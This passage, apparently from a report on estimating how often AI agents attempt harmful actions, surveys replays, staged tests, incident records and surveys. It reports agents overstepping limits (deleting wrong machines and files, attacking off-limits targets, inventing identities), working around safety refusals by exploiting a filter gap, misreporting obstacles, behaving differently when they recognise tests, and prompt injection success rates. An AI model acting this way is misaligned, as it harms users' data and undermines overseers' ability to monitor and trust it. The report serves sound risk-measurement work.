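OpenAI has used replays of its employees' coding work in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These replays are closer to what is needed for LOPA than the chat study is. Severity 3, the second-highest level, covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring.

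| Published in 2026 | Old and new model | Severity 3 or higher | Simulated run picked as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0.01% for both | 47.5% |
| July | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More frequent for GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 0.135% and 0.063% | 42.6% |

The July result comes closest to testing replay on harmful agent actions. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found "increases of similar magnitude" to those in the replay. In one real case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. But some of the replayed work came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's logs. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay pipeline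 in the meantime.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 73 flags of severity 3 or higher for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from about 30% to 69%. A smaller company would learn much less. If the invented firm replayed 10,000 sessions, it could expect about seven attempts from its old model and three or four from a model that was twice as safe. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

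Part of Astra's apparent improvement may be due to missed cases, because the monitor judges severity largely from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true fall would be 30%. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious even without the reasoning, so the monitor should miss fewer deletions than cases of subtle sabotage. References to being tested were also more common in Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and recognising a test may have made Astra more careful.

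The cards are better for comparing two models in the same replay than for comparing results across cards. The severity 3 rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in September was more than 13 times the rate for GPT-5.5 in April, but OpenAI had meanwhile raised the number of misbehaviour categories from six to 11 and changed the severity levels. The rates are also based on flags, not confirmed attempts.

Simulation can help a company even when it doesn't give a rate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents before release, using made-up responses from tools that would otherwise change records. Batches of 100 runs take less than ten minutes and have exposed failed tool calls. The paper recommends the method for development decisions, not as a perfect reproduction of production. If a batch of 100 runs contains no harmful attempts, it rules out only attempt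 rates above about 3%.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

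*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting completed work. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11. WildChat represents agent work poorly, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and few involved tools. *AgentLogs* might be a better starting point.

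### Events too rare to replay

Replay can't measure a behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate its chat experiments could measure is about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The lowest measurable rate is higher for agents because OpenAI has replayed fewer agent runs. Neither model in the Astra comparison triggered severity 4, the top level. By the 3/n rule, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks rules out only rates above about 5.5 in 100,000.

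The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour needs an expected count of about 20, or roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations, to be almost certain of occurring that often. There is also little evidence that the audit works. It would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was the only new misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in the period, and it was fairly common.

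As one remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the skewed sample. The invented firm could replay most of its database jobs and few of its routine edits, then weight the results by each type of task's share of its work.

Anthropic has replayed Claude Code sessions only from the moments just before a real destructive action. According to *Claude Code*, an online summary of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in about 40% of replays of its own sessions, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so in about 15%. These percentages measure how often a model acts destructively at moments selected this way, not how often it does so per year.

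Replaying only the old model's failures also favours the new model. For example, the old model might act destructively on 10% of 1,000 vague cleanup requests and 1% of 1,000 failed deployments, while the new model does so on 1% of the cleanup requests and 10% of the deployments. Each model would act destructively 110 times in total. But 100 of the old model's 110 cases would be cleanup requests, so replaying all 110 with both models would give a rate of about 9% for the old model and 2% for the new one. Anthropic reduced this problem by also replaying sessions in which Mythos Preview had acted destructively, and Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6.

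## Staged tests and extrapolation to rare actions

Logs and replays contain only the dangerous situations that come up in real work, which may be too few to measure. In a staged test, researchers create the situation themselves. They might give an agent a vague cleanup request and a folder with something valuable in it, run this a few hundred times, and count how often the agent deletes the valuable item. Every run includes an opportunity for harm, so even a small test can produce enough attempts to count. The resulting score is the chance of an attempt given an opportunity, not a frequency, because it doesn't depend on how often such opportunities arise.

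### From a test score to a yearly rate

Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong database in 5% of staged runs. In real use, a similar opportunity arises once in 2,000 sessions, and the company runs 50,000 sessions a year.

0.05 × 1/2,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 attempts a year

The agent has 25 opportunities a year to take the harmful action and acts on one in 20. The test measures how often the agent acts when it has the opportunity, and the company already knows how many tasks the agent runs each year. The share of tasks that present the opportunity is usually unknown, because the people who design a test invent the situation and have no reason to find out how common it is.

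This gap matters more than the precision of the test. If the 5% came from ten attempts in 200 runs, the true chance is probably between 3% and 9%. But if the analyst knows only that the opportunity arises between once in 200 and once in 20,000 sessions, the yearly figure could be anything from 12.5 to 0.125.

A company can estimate how often the tested situation arises in real work by searching a random sample of its logs for similar situations. It should find about ten in 20,000 sessions, which is less than five months of work. Observing ten actual attempts would take about 400,000 sessions, or eight years. This shorter wait is the main reason to split the rate in two. However, the method depends on the staged situation closely matching the ones in the logs. If the staged situation is more tempting, the 5% is too high for real work.

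Some opportunities for harmful actions are easy to count, such as refusals of an agent's commands. The Auto-review feature in OpenAI's Codex uses a second model to block commands it judges unsafe and instruct the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI built a test in which every run starts just after such a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in a poorly configured filter. The newer GPT-6 Astra neither retried similar commands nor exploited the gap.

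A filter can log every refusal, so the company can look up how many occur each year. With 5,000 refusals a year, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would imply about 250 efforts to get around a refusal, including 15 that exploit a gap. Most of the 250 wouldn't add to the count of attempts, because a retry belongs to the original attempt and some of the blocked commands would have been harmless.

### Tests without an attacker

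Many staged tests use simulated tools, as OpenAI's replays do. Ruan and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023 with ToolEmu. Tests without an attacker measure overeager actions and honest mistakes, while tests with an attacker measure prompt injection, so an analyst should keep the two sets of scores separate.

OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales applications, with no attacker present. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user.

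| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Users get the policy by default, so the last two columns better represent the deployed product. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions to a fifth but did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

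The zeros are hard to use because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs they came from. By the 3/n rule, no destructive actions in 100 runs would rule out only rates above 3%, so the true rate could still be as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.9%. The same result in 3,000 runs would rule out rates above 0.1%. For a company with 25 opportunities a year, the first bound means at most 0.75 attempts a year and the second means at most 0.025.

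Tests of coding agents produce much higher scores. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, across 20 pairings of four agents with five models and 10,000 recorded runs. The earlier test set by Qu and colleagues gives every pairing the same fixed scenarios, whereas *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out the behaviour, using 24 patterns of overeagerness. Its score therefore depends partly on how well the search for scenarios works. This makes the test useful for finding weaknesses, but its score is a poor estimate of how often an agent is overeager at a typical opportunity.

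Most of these scores also mix severe harm with trivial harm. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In up to 53% of system tasks they altered the working environment, for instance by installing packages or switching to another version of the code, and in up to 79% they created unrequested test or draft scripts. Few of these actions would be as severe as deleting a production table. If one overeager action in 100 were that severe, a score of 20% would imply a severe-harm rate of 0.2% per opportunity.

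Even a single deletion can be hard to grade. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up, and three of them deleted an old settings file, *.env.old*. Such a file may be clutter, or it may hold the only copy of a password.

The wording of a test's instructions can change the score more than a new model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some cases it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). An analyst would therefore need to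 know how often real users state such limits.

### Using staged tests to compare models

A company that is changing models can avoid counting opportunities if both models will have the same ones. It can instead multiply the old model's measured attempt rate by the ratio of the new model's test score to the old model's, as it would with replays. But different tests give different ratios. OpenAI published several for the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

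| Evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes in workplace tests, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Bad outcomes in workplace tests, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Attacking an off-limits server in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Severe flags in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

In the warnings test, each run begins after the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error, and the stakes are mostly low. For the hacking exercise, OpenAI chose the hardest problems it could find and added an easier but forbidden way to get the answer.

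All four staged tests show a larger improvement than the replays. If the invented firm started from 35 attempts a year, the replay ratio would imply about 16 with the new model, and the first row of the table would imply about six. The replays are probably the better guide because they start from real work. In the replays, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, even though the total number of flags fell. The table does not show that increase.

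Later models haven't clearly improved on these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. An analyst would therefore count them as overeagerness, not honest mistakes, and clearer labels on a company's servers might not prevent them.

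### Tests with an attacker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, ran 1,810 prompt injections against OpenAI's models. The planted instructions were meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. OpenAI reports that the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, averaged over the scenarios, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

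LOPA needs the chance that a single planted instruction works, which the 15-try score of 8.5% doesn't determine. If every try had the same independent chance p of working, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085, and p would be about 0.6%. But if 8.5% of the attacks always worked and the rest never did, the chance for a single try would be 8.5%. The score is consistent with anything in between. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so an analyst who uses this score shouldn't credit the same safeguards again as protection layers.

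Results also depend on the choice of attacker. On OpenAI's own injection tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same family as the one in its own tests, which may explain much of the difference.

To turn any of these scores into a yearly rate, the analyst needs the number of planted instructions the agent will read in a year, which attackers decide. Without that number, the analyst can still use a score to answer a conditional question. If an attacker placed 1,000 instructions in an agent's path and each had a 0.6% chance of making the agent attempt a harmful action, the company should expect about six attempts.

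### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A test score is misleading if the agent behaves differently because it has recognised the test. To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 work through six groups of standard tests, covering scheming, cheating, coding and difficult questions. They then showed each full record to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from a test or from real use.

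The copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the staged runs in each group as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named *solution.py*, so a well-disguised agent test might be harder to spot. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

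A model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it while working. A stricter measure is how often the model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test. Williams and colleagues found such mentions in 26.8% of runs in the scheming tests and 1.2% in the cheating tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models mention it more. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and told OpenAI that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. Mowshowitz reports still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

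The effect on a rate can be large. Let r be the share of staged runs in which the model recognises the test, q its attempt rate in those runs, and p its rate in the others:

test score = r × q + (1 − r) × p

Suppose p is 5% and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so q is zero. If it recognises half the tests, the score is 2.5%, an error that hardly matters in LOPA. If it recognises 99%, the score is 0.05%, and the estimate of 1.25 attempts a year drops to 0.0125. Apollo's 50.6% would put Astra near the 50% case, but only if Astra mentions every test it recognises in its written reasoning.

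The score can also be too high, because a model that decides its surroundings are fake may see no reason to be careful, which makes q higher than p. AISI couldn't tell how much this explained Astra's attacks in the hacking exercises, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. But AISI pointed to real security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. If a model makes that mistake in real work too, its reckless behaviour in tests partly predicts its real behaviour.

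In a safety calculation, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. A partial check is to exclude every run in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this with its replays of coding work, where 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's showed awareness. With those runs excluded, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, so the awareness it expressed doesn't account for its improvement. The check can't rule out unexpressed awareness.

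### Extrapolating from the riskiest situations

Even if none of these problems arose and a company could test its agent on realistic situations drawn at random from its work, it would still miss actions too rare to appear in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from a smaller test. The method relies on the fact that a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one once in 1,000 tries, and testers can measure this small probability before any harm occurs in use.

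Their method has five steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the expected use, and estimate for each the probability p of the harmful behaviour. The direct way is to generate many responses and count.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of all the prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
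5. To forecast the riskiest prompt among n, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

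For example, suppose the hypothetical firm tests 1,000 typical sessions and finds that the riskiest 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of an attempt, and that the riskiest session has a 1% chance. Between the 1-in-100 level and the 1-in-1,000 level, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Riskiest session in | −ln p | Chance of an attempt |
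|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

LOPA requires the expected number of attempts per year, which is the sum of these chances over a year's sessions. For the riskiest 1% of 50,000 sessions, the chances on the curve add up to about 2.5 attempts a year. Half of that comes from the riskiest 50 sessions, and the test of 1,000 sessions would have included only about one that risky. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the line continues beyond the test data.

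Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger samples. They compared the method with a simpler one, which fits a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average errors, converted from a log scale to factors.

| What they forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that any prompt draws out a specific piece of dangerous information | 50 times | 250 times |
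| Chance of at least one such output in the whole deployment, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 times | 300 times |
| Share of prompts that draw out a dangerous keyword with high probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Share of setups in which the model picks a misaligned action | 11 times | 13,000 times |

For the first row, the tail method's forecast was too low 34% of the time and the simpler method's 72% of the time.

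The last row is the closest to what an analyst of agents needs, but the "actions" were answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each giving it a different job and personality. They asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it from being shut down, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks. If the method did as well on real agent work, an average error of a factor of 11 would be tolerable in LOPA.

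The amount of computation required is another obstacle. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read p directly from the model's calculations in a single step, because they were interested in one particular output. An agent's deletion may come after hundreds of tool calls whose results vary, so the firm would have to run each session many times. In one smaller experiment, they estimated p by sampling at least 100 short responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million responses in total. The forecasts of the highest p were good, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Since the method uses only the ten highest scores, they suggest giving up early on prompts unlikely to be among them.

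The method also assumes that the test and the deployment involve the same kind of work. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. A forecast can also be badly wrong if the test misses a rare kind of situation. Suppose one session in 5,000 involves a production server mislabelled as a test server, and the agent nearly always tries to wipe it. That would add about ten attempts a year. A random test of 1,000 sessions has an 82% chance of containing no such session, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem.

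### Oversampling risky work and reweighting

Another way to observe rare actions is to oversample risky work. Williams and colleagues suggest this for replays but report no results from it. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting by task mix, except that the company chooses the groups by risk.

Suppose a model reads the invented firm's 50,000 sessions and picks out 500 as high-risk, perhaps because they combine a vague request with production access. Suppose also that the agent makes an attempt in 0.2% of high-risk sessions and almost never in the others. The firm can do 10,000 test runs. A purely random sample would include only about 100 high-risk runs and would probably contain no attempts. If the firm instead runs each high-risk session 16 times, for 8,000 runs, and uses the remaining 2,000 runs on the other sessions, it should see about 16 attempts.

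To correct for the imbalance, the analyst multiplies each attempt by a weight:

weight = group's share of real sessions / group's share of test runs

The weight for a high-risk attempt is 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125. Sixteen attempts therefore count as 0.2 attempts in 10,000 runs, or one a year over 50,000 sessions. Allowing for chance, the rate for this group is between about 0.6 and 1.6 a year. The true range is somewhat wider, because 16 runs of one session give the firm less information than runs of 16 different sessions.

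The method is weakest for the sessions that looked safe. Their weight is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, so a single attempt among those 2,000 runs would add about 25 attempts a year to the estimate. Even if the firm finds none, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 74 a year for this group. The firm can claim a total near one attempt a year only if it has other evidence that the remaining sessions are safe, such as a long record of reviewed logs. Otherwise it should use more of its runs on them, though it would then see fewer attempts in the high-risk group.

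Williams and colleagues add that reweighting can't reveal a risk that comes from a new model's abilities if nothing in the old work would bring it out. A staged test might reveal it, because its designers can invent a situation that has never happened. But the analyst can't reweight an invented situation, because its share of real sessions is unknown.

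## Incident reports, surveys and expert judgement

Logs, replays and staged tests require access to an agent or to records of its work. An insurer, a regulator or a company about to deploy its first agent may have neither. They can still use published incidents, surveys of other companies, measured human error rates and expert opinion.

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* catalogues public reports about agents from 2022 to early September 2026. A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action itself, and in 81 of those someone suffered real harm.

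That is 24%, but it is a share of published reports, and nobody knows how many agent runs lie behind them. It depends mostly on who publishes what:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked an agent in real use, or tried to | 56 | 44 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A researcher disclosed a weakness in a product | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 78 | 1 |

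The last two rows make up 72% of the records, and almost none of those records involve harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, all of them harmless. Excluding that site would raise the share of harmful records to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%, even though the agents' behaviour would be the same.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but this gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records about assistants are researchers' disclosures. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in 13 of 16 cases with fully autonomous agents and in all four with assistants.

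An analyst can't infer the number of attempts from these harms either, because that would require knowing which safeguards were in place and how often they fail. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

Public reports also capture very little of what happens. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage about once in 1,900 coding sessions. At that rate, ten million sessions would produce about 5,300 cases, and OpenAI's staff alone ran at least ten million sessions in five months. The registry lists 34 harmful failures without an attacker, from generative agents worldwide, over nearly five years. The two sources define harm differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

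Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, more than five times the registry's figure. Cyera sells data security products, including one for agents, so it benefits from a high count. The people who compiled the registry also work for a company that sells agent security.

### What the incidents are good for

Incident reports are more useful for finding kinds of attempt that an analyst has overlooked. The full registry has 92 failures without an attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. Only 38 of the 92 involve a generative agent that acted, and most of the others involve autonomous machines that don't use generative AI.

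The compilers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every test places an attacker's instruction in a tool's output (prompt injection), so a company that relied on InjecAgent alone would learn nothing about failures without an attacker, such as overeagerness or honest mistakes. Other tests do cover these failures, including *SNARE* and OpenAI's workplace tests.

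In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. This single report illustrates why an instruction doesn't count as a protection layer.

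The other case is from September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail. The developer was repairing software that analyses stock options, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the live ones. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It then told the developer that it had broken something. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the project's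 stored history was also lost.

All three accounts go back to one Reddit post, which its author or the site has since deleted, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the post. If the post is accurate, the agent had permission to delete files and made an honest mistake about which ones its command would reach.

The public knows about those 11 jobs only because the last one ended in disaster. A developer whose 11 jobs had all gone well would have had no failure to post about, so one disaster in 11 jobs shouldn't be read as a rate of 9%.

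The report is still useful because it identifies an opportunity for harm, the cleanup of a folder that contains links to live files. A company can count these cleanups in its own logs and stage others to measure how often its agents follow the links. Together, the two figures give an estimate that doesn't depend on how many people post about their accidents.

### One incident per organisation per year

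Surveys also count organisations that had no incident, so they seem to supply the missing denominator. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for its report *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, and 65% reported at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the past year. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

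Suppose every organisation has the same average number of incidents a year, λ, and the incidents are independent. Then the Poisson distribution gives:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.65, so λ = −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.05

That is about one incident per organisation per year. Sampling error would only move it between 0.93 and 1.19.

Organisations have different incident rates, however. If 60% of them averaged ten incidents a year and the rest averaged 0.13, 65% would still report at least one, but the overall average would be about six. Differences like this always raise the average that fits a given percentage, because an organisation answers "yes" whether it had one incident or 20. Clustering also raises the average. If incidents come in groups of five with a common cause, 1.05 is the average number of groups a year, which means about five incidents.

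So if the 65% is right, one a year is probably too low. The 65% could be too high, because people who have had an incident may be keener to answer a survey about agents. It could also be too low, because 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and nobody can report incidents involving agents they haven't found.

Even an accurate figure would be hard to use. An "AI agent-related incident" could be a deleted database or a thief using an agent's password. Respondents reported data exposure, disruption and financial losses, and none said there was no material impact on the business, so these incidents are completed harms that got past the safeguards, not attempts. The survey also covered organisations of all sizes and did not measure how much work their agents did. One incident a year is one in 50,000 sessions at the invented firm, but one in 500 at a company that runs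 only 500 sessions a year.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that 47% of 445 professionals had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, which gives a λ of 0.63. That is much too far below the other survey's 65% to be chance. The surveys were only a few months apart, so the difference may come from the wording or from who answered. The 47% survey also found that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their permissions, while only 8% of respondents said this never happens. The remaining four in ten presumably weren't sure.

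The difference between 0.63 and 1.05 is too small to matter in LOPA. A third survey would be more useful if each organisation reported how many incidents it had, what kind they were, and how many sessions its agents ran.

### Borrowing error rates from people

Chemical plants without their own records often take human error probabilities from published tables or calculate them with a standard method. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a review of how well this worked. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies that fuel depots had submitted after the Buncefield explosion, each of which estimated how often someone would overfill a storage tank.

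The total initiating event frequencies ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 per year, a factor of about 50,000. The two extremes came from companies the review calls A and B.

Company A considered a ship that arrives with too much fuel. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for an error in the ship's papers, 0.001 for an outside inspector failing to notice, and 0.1 for the tank operator failing to notice:

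14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is once in about 700,000 years. Company B estimated that its staff would miscalculate the free space in the tank in 4.8% of 192 deliveries, or about nine times a year.

Company B's tank had 14 times as many deliveries, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Company B also counted mistakes whether or not someone later caught them, as LOPA requires, while Company A counted only mistakes that had already got past two checks. After both companies allowed for safeguards, their final accident frequencies still differed by a factor of about 500.

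Chambers and colleagues thought that Company A's frequencies were too low, partly because it had assumed that each check was independent of the others. THERP, a method that Alan Swain developed for estimating human error in technical work, has formulas for checks that aren't. With moderate dependence, if the second person's usual error probability is p, the chance that they err after the first person has erred is:

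(1 + 6p)/7

For p = 0.001 this is 0.14, so the inspector alone would raise Company A's result more than 140-fold. The same caution applies when another copy of the same model checks an agent's work.

The most common fault across the 15 studies was copying values from tables in the standard BS EN 61511 without justifying them. This continued after the industry published better guidance. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe companies that claimed an error probability of 0.001 because it was in the middle of a table's range. HSE's specialists considered this very low and wanted strong evidence for it. One engineer said his company had always used its figures and he didn't know where they came from. Chambers and Pearson also warn that when two sources give an identical value, one source's value may come from the other.

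Company B had used HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, and the reviewers found its results reasonable. HEART starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and raises it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = basic probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × share of effect present + 1]

Suppose the basic probability of an error is 0.003 and time pressure can multiply it by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect is present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability is 0.015. Chambers and Pearson found studies that used the basic probability without adjusting for conditions. In this example, that would make the estimate five times too low. SPAR-H, a simpler method from the American nuclear industry, also multiplies a basic probability by factors such as stress and available time.

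The structure of these methods suits agents, since agents also make errors per task and make more of them under some conditions. The numbers don't, because human error rates depend on fatigue, illness, experience and the time of day, none of which affects an agent in the same way. Other conditions affect agents, some at least as strongly. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model overstepped 25 times as often in one framework as in another. A version of HEART for agents would need a new list of conditions, with multipliers measured on agents.

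An error rate borrowed from human studies could be far from the rates in the log evidence. The usual figure for a trained, unstressed person is 0.01 errors per task. If each of the invented firm's 50,000 sessions counts as one task, that gives 500 errors a year. The firm would have about 26 cases of hard-to-reverse damage a year at the rate Tang and colleagues found, and between 0.5 and 5 moderate alerts at the rate OpenAI had. The human figure covers every serious error in a task, and most errors by an agent wouldn't destroy anything. A company with no other evidence might use 0.01 as a deliberately pessimistic starting value, but it shouldn't cite the human studies as evidence about its agents.

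### Asking experts

Experts can at least consider the agent in question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, sets out a procedure for using expert judgement. Like LOPA, the method starts with how often a chain of events begins. It multiplies that frequency by the probability that the chain runs to the end, then by the size of the harm.

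Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every factor. The experts then discuss their differences and estimate again, which is called a Delphi study. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible results.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models that SaferAI built of different cyberattacks by people who use AI. For one of these models, nine security experts estimated how much AI would change each factor. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts per attacker per year, than about probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds. They also disagreed more about more capable AI systems.

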